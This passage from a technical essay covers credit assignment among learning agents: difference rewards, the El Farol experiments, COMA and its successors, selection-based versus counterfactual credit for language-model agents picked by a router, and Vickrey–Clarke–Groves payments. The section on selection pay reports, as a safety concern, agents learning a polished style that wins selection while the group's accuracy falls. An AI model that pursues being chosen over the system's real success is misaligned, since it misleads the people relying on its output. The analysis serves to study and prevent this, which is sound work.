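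A reward that compares the agent's action with its own average behavior can still serve as a learning signal. Suppose an agent helps with probability $p$, which adds 3 to $G$, and otherwise does severe harm, which subtracts 10. Its average effect on $G$ is $3p - 10(1-p) = 13p - 10$, which increases at a rate of 13 as $p$ rises. At $p = 1/2$ this average, the baseline, is −3.5, so helping earns 6.5 and severe harm earns −6.5. Policy gradient multiplies each reward by the rate at which that action's probability changes with $p$, which is +1 for helping and −1 for harm. The sum is 6.5 + 6.5 = 13, the correct rate. This calculation holds the baseline constant as $p$ changes. If it also subtracted the baseline's own increase, at a rate of 13, the total would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing.

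Learners that store a value for each action have more trouble. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem. An agent computes its aristocrat utility from its current action probabilities, but those probabilities change once it starts to maximise that reward, so the reward it was using is no longer its aristocrat utility. The agent that used to do severe harm 80% of the time would have recorded 0 + 8.4 = 8.4 for doing nothing during that period. If it later helps 80% of the time, helping earns only 0.6, so an agent that compared the stored numbers would go back to doing nothing. Giving old rewards less weight reduces the error, but Wolpert and Tumer found it easier in practice to use a baseline that does not depend on the agent's probabilities.

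Even for policy gradient, the agent's own average is not always the least noisy baseline. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that its distance from the baseline with the lowest variance depends on how strongly the score varies with the size of the nudge that each action produces. Suppose an agent helps 90% of the time and otherwise does severe harm, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of helping. Its own average is 1.7, but the best baseline is −8.7 because the rare action produces by far the larger nudge. Zero, the baseline for doing nothing, is closer to the best baseline, so the variance of a single nudge is 6.8 with zero and 9.7 with the agent's own average. But the best baseline is usually infeasible to compute in complex problems, and Zhao and Xie regard a baseline that errs upward as an advantage.

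### The El Farol experiments

The earlier experiments had always used absence as the comparison. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer tested whether a different comparison would work better, using the bar problem, a variant of Brian Arthur's El Farol problem. Challet and Marsili's *Shedding light on El Farol* describes the original problem, in which 100 customers independently decide whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, and nobody enjoys a crowded night.

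*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Wolpert and Tumer, describes a set of runs in which 60 agents each chose one of seven attendance patterns every week. A pattern was a single night in the simplest version and covered two to six nights in the others. Each night's score was again $y\,e^{-y/c}$, with $c$ rising from 3 for one night to 15 for six to keep crowding roughly comparable. In the one-night version, the best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, which gives a $G$ of about 6.6. Spreading the agents evenly gives about 3.4.

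The agents again kept running estimates of their rewards, and a setting called the temperature controlled how often they tried patterns with low estimates. Four rewards competed:

- the shared reward, $G$ itself
- a difference reward with absence as the comparison
- a difference reward compared with going on all seven nights
- a difference reward compared with the average pattern, which in the one-night version means a seventh of a visit every night

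For the average pattern, Wolpert and Tumer assumed that an agent chose all patterns equally often. They called this a crude approximation, since agents stop choosing uniformly as they learn, but it still did best. In the one-night version, groups that used the average pattern quickly reached the optimum, and groups that used absence as the comparison quickly reached what the paper calls quite good performance. The shared reward and the comparison with going every night did much worse.

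A calculation suggests that the average helps by keeping the level of the reward steadier as the group's behavior changes. Early on, with 60 agents spread as evenly as possible, four nights have nine visitors and three have eight. Every night is overcrowded, so an agent on a nine-visitor night earns −0.108 compared with absence, but almost exactly 0 compared with the average pattern. If the group then moves to the best arrangement and the agent ends up on the packed night, it earns about 0 compared with absence and 0.007 compared with the average pattern. The change shifts the reward against absence by about 0.11 and the reward against the average by less than 0.01. This matters because each agent estimates the value of different nights from different weeks, so a drift in the level of the reward gets mixed up with the difference between the nights.

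Comparing an agent's choice with going every night worked badly when agents attended only a few nights. When they attended six, it worked as well as comparing with the average pattern, which was then nearly the same. This agrees with the theory that the comparison should be close to what an agent typically does. Comparing with absence fits the theory less well. When agents attend six nights, absence is as far from the average pattern as going every night is when they attend one, yet performance dropped only slightly. This may be because one visitor more or less makes little difference on a night with about 50.

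Groups that used the average pattern also tolerated a wider range of temperatures, and the choice of comparison strongly affected how well performance held up as the number of agents grew. But the average pattern requires communicating the attendance for all seven nights, just as the shared reward does.

Wolpert and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of people choosing formats for their home music systems. Each of 100 agents picked three of four formats. An agent was happier if it shared a format with its neighbours on a ring, if it liked the format, and if many others used it, since popularity lowered the price. Comparing an agent's choice with having no formats, which resembles the economists' treatment of marginal contribution, gave clearly worse results than comparing it with having all four. Having three formats is much closer to having all four than to having none.

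These experiments approximate aristocrat utility or replace it with something simpler, but Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports results for the utility itself. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. Because each agent had only two actions, averaging $G$ over them took just one additional evaluation. Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, it outperformed a greedy search that tried new sets and kept any improvement by up to a factor of twenty. Only the agents using aristocrat utility benefited much from having more devices to choose from. However, the runs lasted only 200 steps, which is very little time for a search over 1,000 devices.

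In lecture notes on this work, Vidal reduced the practical advice to rewarding each agent with the wonderful life utility and trying to use the agent's average action as the fixed comparison. He added that it was not yet known how well the approach would work in more complex domains.

### COMA and its later record

The best-known attempt to bring aristocrat utility to such a domain is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, the method of Foerster and colleagues. It replaces the extra simulations with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the group's future return $Q(s, z)$ from the state $s$ and the joint action $z$. Agent $i$ then learns from

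$$A_i(s,z) = Q(s,z) - \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,Q\big(s,(z_{-i},a)\big)$$

COMA's baseline is the critic's prediction averaged over the actions the agent might have taken, with the others' actions held fixed, so nobody has to choose a default action. The baseline depends on the policy, but this causes no self-consistency problem because COMA uses the result only to make small updates to the policy.

A network with a separate output for every joint action would soon become too large, since five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as an input and predicts a value for each action of the remaining agent, so it needs only ten outputs. It can also receive the full state, which the agents don't see, because it is used only in training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone.

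Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. They made the battles harder than in earlier research by sharply reducing each unit's field of view and removing the built-in commands that combine moving with attacking. On average, COMA did significantly better than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods they tried and better than versions of itself with parts removed. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

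That was in 2017, and later comparisons have been much less favourable to COMA. Zhao and Xie tested it and several newer methods on eleven StarCraft tasks. They trained all the methods in the same framework, aiming to change only the quantity from which the agents learn. COMA won between 0% and 7% of its battles, while MAPPO, a widely used method whose baseline averages over the actions of all the agents at once, won between about 40% and 99.5%. In battles between two sides of 25 marines, COMA won none and MAPPO nearly all. Zhao and Xie cite three earlier studies, from 2020 to 2022, that also found COMA performing poorly.

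The gap is surprising, because MAPPO gives every agent the same signal and does not try to separate one agent's contribution from another's. In theory, the baseline alone cannot explain the gap, since neither method's baseline changes the expected gradient when the values are exact. Zhao and Xie repeat a suggestion from earlier work that COMA's agents settle on actions that are safe while their partners are still unskilled, and miss better ones that require coordination. Errors in the critic are another possible cause, since COMA relies on predictions for actions the agent did not take. But when Zhao and Xie used COMA's baseline with their own critic, which has a more modern design, the agents still won only 0.9% of battles on one task and 0.3% on another.

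COMA's baseline was useful when combined with others. Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, combines it with MAPPO's baseline and one that averages over the actions of a group of closely related agents. On the two tasks just mentioned, MACA won 87.0% and 75.8% of games, but only 78.1% and 61.9% without COMA's baseline. So the comparison with an agent's own average seems to carry useful information, even though agents that learned from it alone almost never won. Difference rewards also did well in Moghaddasi's wildfire test, which used exact replays instead of a critic, so the StarCraft results don't count against difference rewards in general.

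By 2026 some researchers were trying to remove the noise without choosing a comparison. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes methods like COMA as mainly a way to reduce the variance of the gradient. Its method starts from the agents' separate payoffs instead of a single group score, and removes from each agent's learning signal any payoff that its action could not yet have affected. A difference reward would also cancel those payoffs. In a set of food-gathering games, MAPPO scored 0.58 when each agent learned from its own payoff, 0.77 when all learned from the total, and 0.85 with the irrelevant payoffs removed.

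This approach still counts harm to others, because the payoffs an agent can affect stay in its signal. But it requires knowing which agents can affect which others. Le and Ta's program estimated this from data by checking whether what happened to one agent helped to predict what another had done. The estimates worked almost as well as a hand-made map of these influences in the food-gathering games, but brought no improvement in a simplified version of the StarCraft battles.

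## Credit when only one agent's output is used

The workshop agent harmed its neighbours by making them wait. Language models that compete to answer the same question can harm the group without interfering with each other's work. Each agent proposes an answer, a program called a router picks one to send to the user, and only that answer gets a score. An agent causes harm by displacement when the router picks its wrong answer over another agent's right one, because the group loses a point it would have had without that agent.

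A common training rule gives the score to the agent whose answer the router picked and nothing to the others. Ben-Gal and Tong call this winner-take-all, and it amounts to pay for selection. Their smallest example has two agents. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the scores of the two answers. Without agent 1, the router would always pick agent 2's answer, so agent 1's contribution is

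$$(0.8R_1 + 0.2R_2) - R_2 = 0.8\,(R_1 - R_2)$$

This is a difference reward with absence as the comparison, averaged over the router's random choice.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average group score | Selection pay of agent 1 | Contribution of agent 1 | Score taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

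When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing, since the group would have scored 1 without it, but its selection pay averages 0.8. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the group's score by 0.8 and gets selection pay of 0. It also gets 0 when both answers are wrong, although it then does no harm. In every row, agent 1's selection pay equals its contribution plus the amount by which its presence reduces agent 2's pay.

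Selection pay always gives the whole score to one agent, so the agents' rewards add up to $G$. As the workshop and bar examples showed, rewards can add up to $G$ without being aligned.

### What selection pay teaches

In the case the table shows, agent 1 would still learn to give right answers from selection pay. The router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 in every row, so correcting a wrong answer raises both its selection pay and $G$ by 0.8. The amount agent 1 takes from agent 2 depends only on agent 2's answer, so it works like a baseline. However, a designer who used selection pay to decide which agents to keep would overrate agent 1.

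Problems arise when an agent's answer affects its chance of selection, as it does with most routers that read the answers. Suppose agent 1 can write in a plain style and be right 60% of the time, or in a polished style that the router is more likely to select and be right 50% of the time. Agent 2 is right 90% of the time.

| | Plain | Polished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the router picks agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
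| Selection pay of agent 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Selection pay of agent 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| Group score | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.17 |

If agents are rewarded for being selected, agent 1 learns the polished style, and its reward would rise while the group did worse. Ben-Gal and Tong regard this as a safety concern because it trains agents to pursue selection instead of the system's success.

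They prove that the error always has this form. Let $U_j$ be the average reward that agent $j$ collects through selection, and let $J$ be the average of $G$. Exactly one agent collects each score, so $J$ is the sum of all the $U_j$. If $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to agent $i$'s parameters, then

$$\nabla_i U_i = \nabla_i J - \nabla_i \sum_{j \neq i} U_j$$

Selection pay moves the agent in the direction on the left, while the designer wants it to move along $\nabla_i J$. The last term is the bias, which measures how much return a change in the agent's policy takes from its competitors. In the example, switching to the polished style lowers $J$ by 0.17 but takes 0.27 from agent 1's competitors, so agent 1's pay rises by −0.17 + 0.27 = 0.10.

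The bias vanishes exactly when the competitors' expected return, as a function of the agent's own output, is uncorrelated with every component of the nudge $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. A simple way to guarantee this is a router that ignores the answers, for example by picking one at random. The agent then can't lower its competitors' expected return by changing what it writes.

The bias isn't always harmful, even when the router reads the answers. If the router scores better answers higher, then under some further conditions selection-based credit exaggerates the benefit of changes that improve an agent's answers, which encourages the agent to make them.

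Rewarding an agent only when its answer is selected also encourages gambling. Ben-Gal and Tong compare a safe answer worth 1/2 with a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, under a router that favours more valuable answers. If the competitor's answer is worth 1/2 and the router picks an answer worth $r$ with probability $e^r/(e^r + e^{1/2})$, the safe answer earns an average reward of 0.25 and the gamble 0.31. They warn that this pressure can favour risky outputs over good safe ones. In this case, though, the gamble also raises the group's average score from 0.50 to 0.56, because the router passes over many of the failures. The example shows that the agent's reward depends on risk, but the polished style is a clearer case of harm.

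The direct evidence that the bias damages learning comes from eight small simulated systems. In each, three agents chose among three actions, and every action had a fixed value and a fixed score that the router used. Agents trained on the shared reward achieved, on average, 98.9% of the possible improvement over their starting policies. Agents trained on selection pay achieved 84.8% on average and ended lower in all eight systems.

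### Removing the agent or redrawing its output

A designer who wants to reward an agent for its contribution rather than for being selected has to choose a counterfactual. Under removal, the designer deletes the agent and reruns the router on the remaining answers. Under redrawing, which Ben-Gal and Tong call retention, the agent stays in the group and the baseline averages over the answers its current policy might have produced. Redrawing is thus a form of aristocrat utility that weights each answer by the agent's probability of producing it.

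In the example of the two styles, the group would score 0.9 without agent 1, so removal gives a credit of −0.15 for the plain style and −0.32 for the polished one. If agent 1 currently uses each style half the time, the group's average score is 0.665, and redrawing gives 0.085 for the plain style and −0.085 for the polished one. Both methods put the polished style 0.17 below the plain one, so the agent learns to write plainly under either. But only removal shows that the group would be better off without agent 1, whichever style it uses.

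Redrawing an agent's answer works in more systems than removing the agent. A router can choose among the remaining answers when one agent is missing, but a chain of agents may stop working. Many routers also mix a preference for high-scoring answers with some random exploration. The designer has to rerun the whole selection rule without the removed agent, because the old probabilities would still depend on its answer even after rescaling. The baseline would then depend on the agent's own action, which could bias the gradient.

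The change in value from removing one agent from the full group is always a valid training signal. The Shapley value also averages in the value that the agent adds to smaller groups, which may not be a valid signal.

### Estimating the score of an answer that nobody graded

To calculate a removal contribution, the designer needs to know how the other answers would have scored, but only the answer that the router picked gets a grade. One solution is to train a model to predict the missing scores. A doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and corrects it whenever the router happens to pick that answer:

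$$\text{estimate} = \text{prediction} + \frac{\text{score} - \text{prediction}}{\text{chance of selection}}$$

When the router picks a different answer, the estimate is the model's predicted score. Suppose an answer is right and should score 1, the model predicts 0.4, and the router picks the answer 1% of the time. The estimate is 0.4 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.4 + 0.6/0.01 = 60.4 in the remaining case. The average is 1, the correct score, but the individual estimates give a learner a very noisy signal.

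Ben-Gal and Tong also designed a hybrid signal that avoids the division. It uses predictions to cancel some of the randomness in the router's choice, and subtracts a baseline computed from the predicted scores of the other agents' answers. Its gradient is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own output. However, the signal's average value may not equal the agent's contribution, so it can be used to train an agent, but not to determine reliably whether that agent did harm.

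They measured the noise of these signals on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Three agents shared the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but each had its own prompt and small set of trainable parameters. For each problem, every agent wrote four answers, and the router made four picks, each from a set containing one answer per agent. For each signal, the researchers divided the average squared size of an agent's update by the average squared size under the shared reward. A ratio below 1 means the signal is less noisy than the shared reward.

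| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pay | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact contribution, which requires grading every answer, was much less noisy than the shared reward, so the noise in the doubly robust estimate came from the estimation. This noise got worse as the router learned to prefer some agents and rarely picked the others. The ratio reached 38.8 for the agent that the router picked most of the time, because that agent's baseline depends on answers the router almost never picked.

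Over both stages of training, the hybrid signal had a ratio of 0.73. It predicted whether an answer was right from the share of the other answers to the same problem that ended in the same number. With the router's learned predictor, the ratio was 1.10. It rose to 1.92 when the researchers standardised the updates, as the widely used training method GRPO does, so the advantage may not carry over to common training set-ups.

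Ben-Gal and Tong recorded eleven predictions before these measurements, and nine held. One failure was technical. One agent's measured nudges did not average to zero, though exact ones must. The researchers later corrected the measurement, which had little effect on the ratios. The other failure concerned displacement. They expected that after training, the average update under selection pay would differ from the average under the shared reward, but the measured difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The bias of selection pay has therefore been proved and is clear in small simulations, but these measurements did not detect it in language models.

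### Training with three agents and with nine

With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the rewards. In seven sets of runs, each with 500 updates, accuracy on the test problems rose by 4.6 percentage points under the shared reward, 3.4 under the doubly robust estimate and 3.3 under the hybrid signal. All four predictions about training failed, including the main one, that the hybrid signal would beat the doubly robust estimate. In one hybrid run, an agent's accuracy fell from 54% to 22% in the second half of training. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

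An earlier three-agent study included a selection-based reward with a learned router. The researchers expected it to do worst, but its agents gained 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for agents on the shared reward. This is weak evidence in either direction, because only two of the runs with the selection-based reward finished and a numerical precision problem hampered the training of two of the three agents.

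Each team in the nine-agent experiment had three untrained agents in one role and three copies of an agent in each of the other two roles. The three copies in a role started identical, but one learned from the shared reward, one from selection pay, and one from a doubly robust removal estimate that used agreement between answers as its predictor. All the copies worked in the same team, so a lucky or unlucky team could not distort the comparison.

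The router picked each answer with probability 1/9, so the doubly robust estimate never divided by a tiny number. For one of the two trained roles, the estimate's noise relative to the shared reward before training was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. The figures for the other role were similar. The main test used 15 teams and three learning rates, which set the size of each update. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, how many of ten copies collapsed (ended more than five points below the untrained agent).

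| Learning rate | Shared reward | Selection pay | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0) | +2.1 (0) | +4.6 (0) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0) | +6.5 (0) | +4.9 (0) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4) | +2.4 (1) | +8.3 (0) |

The copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 experiments. Part of the average advantage comes from the collapses at the highest learning rate. When Ben-Gal and Tong used the best learning rate for each signal, the advantage was 5.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 20.

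They had also predicted that the removal estimate would beat selection pay. It won 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to pass their test, and selection pay did better at the middle learning rate. Selection pay was such a strong competitor because the uniform router picked at random, which removed the bias, and because selection pay was about a third as noisy as the shared reward. All three signals had the same average update, which pushed each agent to make its own answers more accurate.

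The nine-agent result is therefore good evidence that a contribution signal is learnable. It can't show whether the charge for displacement works, because no agent could gain a larger share of the picks by writing differently. A direct test would need a large team of language models and a router that reads their answers.

### Removal and redrawing in a chain of agents

Other researchers have used both counterfactuals with agents that work one after another. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, an agent called the Thinker writes reasoning, and a second agent, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. The method removes the Thinker by having the Solver answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of this solo answer. The credit is negative if the Thinker's reasoning leads the Solver away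 from a right answer. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

With four base models, removal credit improved accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points over the shared reward. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the results ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With another training algorithm and another model, accuracy on MATH500 was 84.4% with removal credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and removal credit used extra computation to score the solo answers, so the small gains on MATH500 are weak evidence that it trains better teams.

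Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent measures the value of its presence instead of the value of its message. Removal also gives the later agents an input they might never see in normal work, as in the radiology team. The resulting error shifts the credit for every message at that point in the chain by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of the agent's possible messages. But it can distort comparisons between agents, and more runs do not reduce it. A designer who wants to know whether the group would do better without an agent does want to measure part of that shift, but the shift also includes the later agents' reaction to a strange input.

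C3 redraws an agent's message by returning to the moment before the agent wrote it, sampling several alternatives from the same agent, and running the rest of the chain from each one. An alternative's credit is its average final score minus the average for the others. This requires a record of everything later agents read, including tool results and stored memories. If something outside the record affects the outcome, the replay may be inaccurate.

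The researchers trained a team of two agents, one that wrote a plan and one that wrote the solution, with five runs per method. On MATH500 the team reached 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% with MAPPO. These runs limited the agents to short outputs. With a limit four times as long and one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.3 points across four benchmarks, and MAPPO by 1.2. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in that setting because it regenerates only the messages after the one under test. The comparison did not include a team trained with removal credit, so it doesn't show which counterfactual trains better.

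Chen and colleagues also checked whether redrawing gives consistent credit in longer chains. They sampled four alternatives to the first agent's message, ran the rest of the chain four times from each, and split those runs into halves. The correlation between the two halves' rankings of the messages was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The correlation fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the final score in the longer chain, though the noise also roughly doubled.

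## Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

An auctioneer usually lacks the numbers that a difference reward requires, which a designer can get by grading an answer or replaying a fire. Only the bidders know what an item is worth to them, and they may gain by misstating it. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) gives the example of users competing for disk space on a data server. If the operator simply asked each user how much they valued the space and divided it accordingly, self-interested users would exaggerate.

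Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies rules for reaching good outcomes even when participants are selfish and have private preferences. When the aim is to maximize total value, the standard solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. It charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others, which makes reporting preferences honestly the best strategy.

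### From reports to payments

Suppose a group must choose one outcome $x$, such as who gets an item. Agent $i$ values outcome $x$ at $v_i(x)$, and nobody else knows this number. An agent's payoff is its value for the outcome minus its payment, so an agent that gets an item worth 10 to it and pays 8 is 2 better off.

Each agent $i$ reports a value $\hat v_i(x)$ for every outcome $x$, truthfully or not. The mechanism then chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value, $\sum_j \hat v_j(x)$.

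Groves proposed paying each agent the sum of the others' reported values for the chosen outcome. Consider an auction of one item that is worth 10 to bidder A, 8 to B and 3 to C. If all three report honestly, A gets the item and no cash, while B and C each receive 10 in cash. Each bidder ends up with 10, the total value of the outcome to the group, so the payments create a shared reward. The scheme is expensive for the auctioneer, who gives away the item and pays out 20.

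The mechanism can recover the money by subtracting from each agent's payment an amount $h_i$ that depends only on the other agents' reports. Clarke's rule sets $h_i$ to the highest total the others could have reached without the agent. The agent's net charge is then

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

| Bidder | Value of the item | Others' best total without the bidder | Others' total with the bidder | Charge | Net gain |
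|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A pays 8, the harm to B, who would have won the item without A. B and C pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the outcome. For a single item, VCG is therefore the same as Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If there were two identical items and each bidder wanted only one, A and B would both win, and each would pay 3, the harm to C.

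**Theorem.** Whatever the other agents report, no report gives agent $i$ a higher payoff than its true values.

**Proof.** After payments, the agent's payoff is

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*) - h_i$$

Its own report has no effect on $h_i$ and affects the other terms only through the choice of $x^*$. The mechanism chooses $x^*$ to maximise $\hat v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x)$. If the agent reports $\hat v_i = v_i$, the mechanism maximises exactly the first two terms of the agent's payoff, and no other report can make them larger. ∎

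The alignment argument applies here too, because the agent receives a total minus a term it cannot affect. B could win by reporting 11, but would pay 10 for an item worth 8 to it. A would pay 8 whether it reported 9 or 20, and if it reported less than 8, it would lose the item and its gain of 2.

This total is the agent's true value plus the others' reported values, which may be false. Suppose B values the item at 8 but reports 11. A, who values it at 10, could still win by reporting 12. This would raise the true total from 8 to 10, but A would pay 11 and lose 1, so A does better to report 10 and let B win. Parkes notes that Groves payments align an agent with the true total only when the others are honest, although honesty is the agent's best response either way. He also cites a result that only Groves payments make honesty the best strategy in a mechanism that always selects the outcome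 with the highest total. The proof covers one agent at a time and an exact maximum, so it does not apply to bidders who act together or use several names, or to a mechanism that only approximates the best outcome.

### What the others do when an agent is removed

Garrido-Merchán describes the VCG payment and the difference reward that compares against an agent's absence as the same formula, used in one case to make truth-telling optimal and in the other to reduce the variance of a policy gradient. This is right if the agents' actions are their reports. If we delete only A's report, the mechanism gives the item to B and $G$ falls from 10 to 8, so A's difference reward is 2, which equals its net gain in the auction. Parkes makes the same connection between the wonderful life utility and VCG, provided that the agents play a reporting game of this kind and $G$ is the sum of their payoffs.

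The two numbers differ when the agents act directly. Suppose the item is a machine, A is using it, and B and C are staying away. If A stayed away too and the others didn't react, the machine would be unused and $G$ would be 0, so A's difference reward is 10, with no charge for harm. The VCG baseline is instead the best the others could do without A. B would use the machine and get 8 from it, so A keeps 2.

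If the others can carry on as before once the agent has gone, the VCG charge is at least as high as the charge with their actions frozen, because VCG takes the maximum over a set of arrangements that includes the frozen one. The difference between the two charges is what the others could gain by changing their actions. Suppose A's use of the machine also makes noise that costs C 1. The frozen comparison charges A 1 for the noise. VCG charges A 9, with 1 for the noise and 8 for B's lost opportunity.

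Which number better describes the harm depends on whether B would really have stepped in. The router in the previous section is an intermediate case because it chose again among the remaining answers after an agent was removed, but used its usual rule, which may not pick the best one.

By the alignment theorem, agents that act directly have the same incentives under either baseline. Suppose B and C stay away and there is no noise. Under the frozen comparison, A earns 10 for using the machine and 0 for not using it. With the others' best total of 8 as the baseline, A earns 2 for using it and −8 for not using it. The difference is 10 in both cases.

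But if the agents submit reports and a mechanism assigns the machine, freezing the assignment removes the incentive to report honestly. B could report 11 and get the machine. If B were then removed and the rest of the assignment stayed the same, the machine would stand idle, so B would pay nothing and keep the full value of 8. The frozen comparison fails because it relies on an assignment that B's own report determined. VCG avoids this by keeping only the others' reports fixed and recomputing the assignment without B.

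### Adding payments to existing motives

Difference rewards and VCG also differ in what the designer knows and controls. The designer of a difference reward knows $G$ and writes the agent's entire reward. The designer of a VCG mechanism has to learn the agents' values from the agents themselves, and can only add payments to motives they already have. Parkes observes that if a designer could set payoffs directly and nobody had private information, an expert in mechanism design would see no incentive problem left to solve. Wolpert and Tumer worked on the problem that remains, how quickly simple learners reach a good outcome.

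A designer who copies a VCG payment into a training procedure also has to include the agent's own value for the outcome in the reward. Bidder A in the auction pays 8 but still wants the item because it is worth 10 to A. A program that received only −8 for getting the item would learn never to bid.

People and firms can also refuse to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if an honest agent's payoff is never negative. Under Clarke's rule, that payoff is the group's best total value minus the best total the others could reach without the agent. Ng and colleagues show that it is never negative if no agent values any outcome negatively. Adding an agent then cannot lower the best total, because the group could keep the outcome that was best for the others.

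Harm, however, usually means negative values. Suppose the workshop agent would gain 7 from taking the machine, while its four neighbours would still lose 2 each. Taking the machine is worth 7 − 8 = −1 in total, so the mechanism rejects it. Without any one of the neighbours, the remaining agents would gain 7 − 6 = 1 in total from taking it. Each neighbour's presence therefore changes the decision, and each pays 1 to avoid a loss of 2. The agent that wanted the machine pays nothing. A VCG payment equals the loss an agent's presence causes everyone else, and a potential victim's presence can cause such a loss too. If a neighbour stayed out of the mechanism, the agent would take the machine and the neighbour would lose 2 instead of paying 1.

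Ng and colleagues find a similar oddity in the sale of a good that already has an owner. Suppose the seller values it at 3 and a buyer values it at 10. Under Clarke's rule, the buyer gets the good and pays 3 to the mechanism, but the seller receives nothing and is 3 worse off. If the buyer valued the good at 2, the seller would keep it but have to pay 2.

One remedy is to choose $h_i$ so that nobody pays when there is no sale. In a sale the buyer then pays 3 and the seller receives 10, which leaves each of them 7 better off and the mechanism 7 short. Ng and colleagues also consider having the mechanism buy the good and then auction it, but this requires a subsidy too. Parkes reports that, among mechanisms that always reach the highest total, reward honesty and keep participation voluntary, VCG leaves the mechanism with the most money on average. Switching to another such mechanism would therefore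 not generally remove the shortfall.

A surplus also gives bidders a reason to misreport if they share it. Suppose the three bidders own the item jointly and agree to split A's payment of 8 equally, so each gets back 2.67. B could now report 9.9 instead of 8. A would still win but would pay 9.9, and B's share would rise to 3.30. To keep the reports honest, the bidders have to let the money leave the group. Holmstrom's partners faced the same difficulty. For cases where the payments must add up to zero, Ng and colleagues point to a variant called the balanced team mechanism.

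### Payments for bidders that learn

VCG assumes that participants work out their best strategy and follow it. Simple learning programs have to find it by trial and error, and the choice of $h_i$ affects how fast they learn, as the choice of comparison does for difference rewards. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) compares the wonderful life utility, when its baseline is the agent's absence, to Groves's mechanism and to Vickrey's road tolls. Tumer and Agogino regard their framework as more general because it also allows baselines that can't naturally be read as setting a payment for an externality. In their simulation of 100 rovers collecting tokens on a grid of 1,024 squares, using a rover's average action as the baseline gave clearly better results than using its absence.

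Parkes applied this idea to VCG in a hybrid called VCG-WLU. Clarke's rule subtracts the best total the others could reach without the agent, while VCG-WLU subtracts the total the group would have reached with an average agent in its place. This amount doesn't depend on the agent's own report either, so reporting honestly is still the best strategy.

Suppose bidders' values for an item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. If the two highest bids are 0.9 and 0.7, the winner pays 0.7 under both Clarke's rule and Parkes's rule. If they are 0.4 and 0.3, the winner pays 0.3 under Clarke's rule but 0.5 under Parkes's, because an average agent in its place would have raised the total value to 0.5. Under Parkes's rule, the winner therefore has a net loss of 0.1, and each loser pays 0.1.

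Under this rule, an agent may now end up worse off by taking part. Parkes shows that it can still gain on average if it must decide whether to take part before it learns its own value. When the highest rival value $y$ is below 0.5, the higher of $y$ and the agent's own value averages $(1+y^2)/2$, which exceeds 0.5. For $y = 0.3$, the agent's expected gain is 0.045. This guarantee is weaker, and it is useful only if the agents commit in advance.

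Parkes tested the rules on groups of learning agents that played the same game many times. In each round, each agent reported one of six multiples of its true value, using Boltzmann learning to choose among them, as in the bar experiments. The comparison also included Groves payments with nothing subtracted, which amount to a shared reward. Parkes tuned the learning settings separately for each rule.

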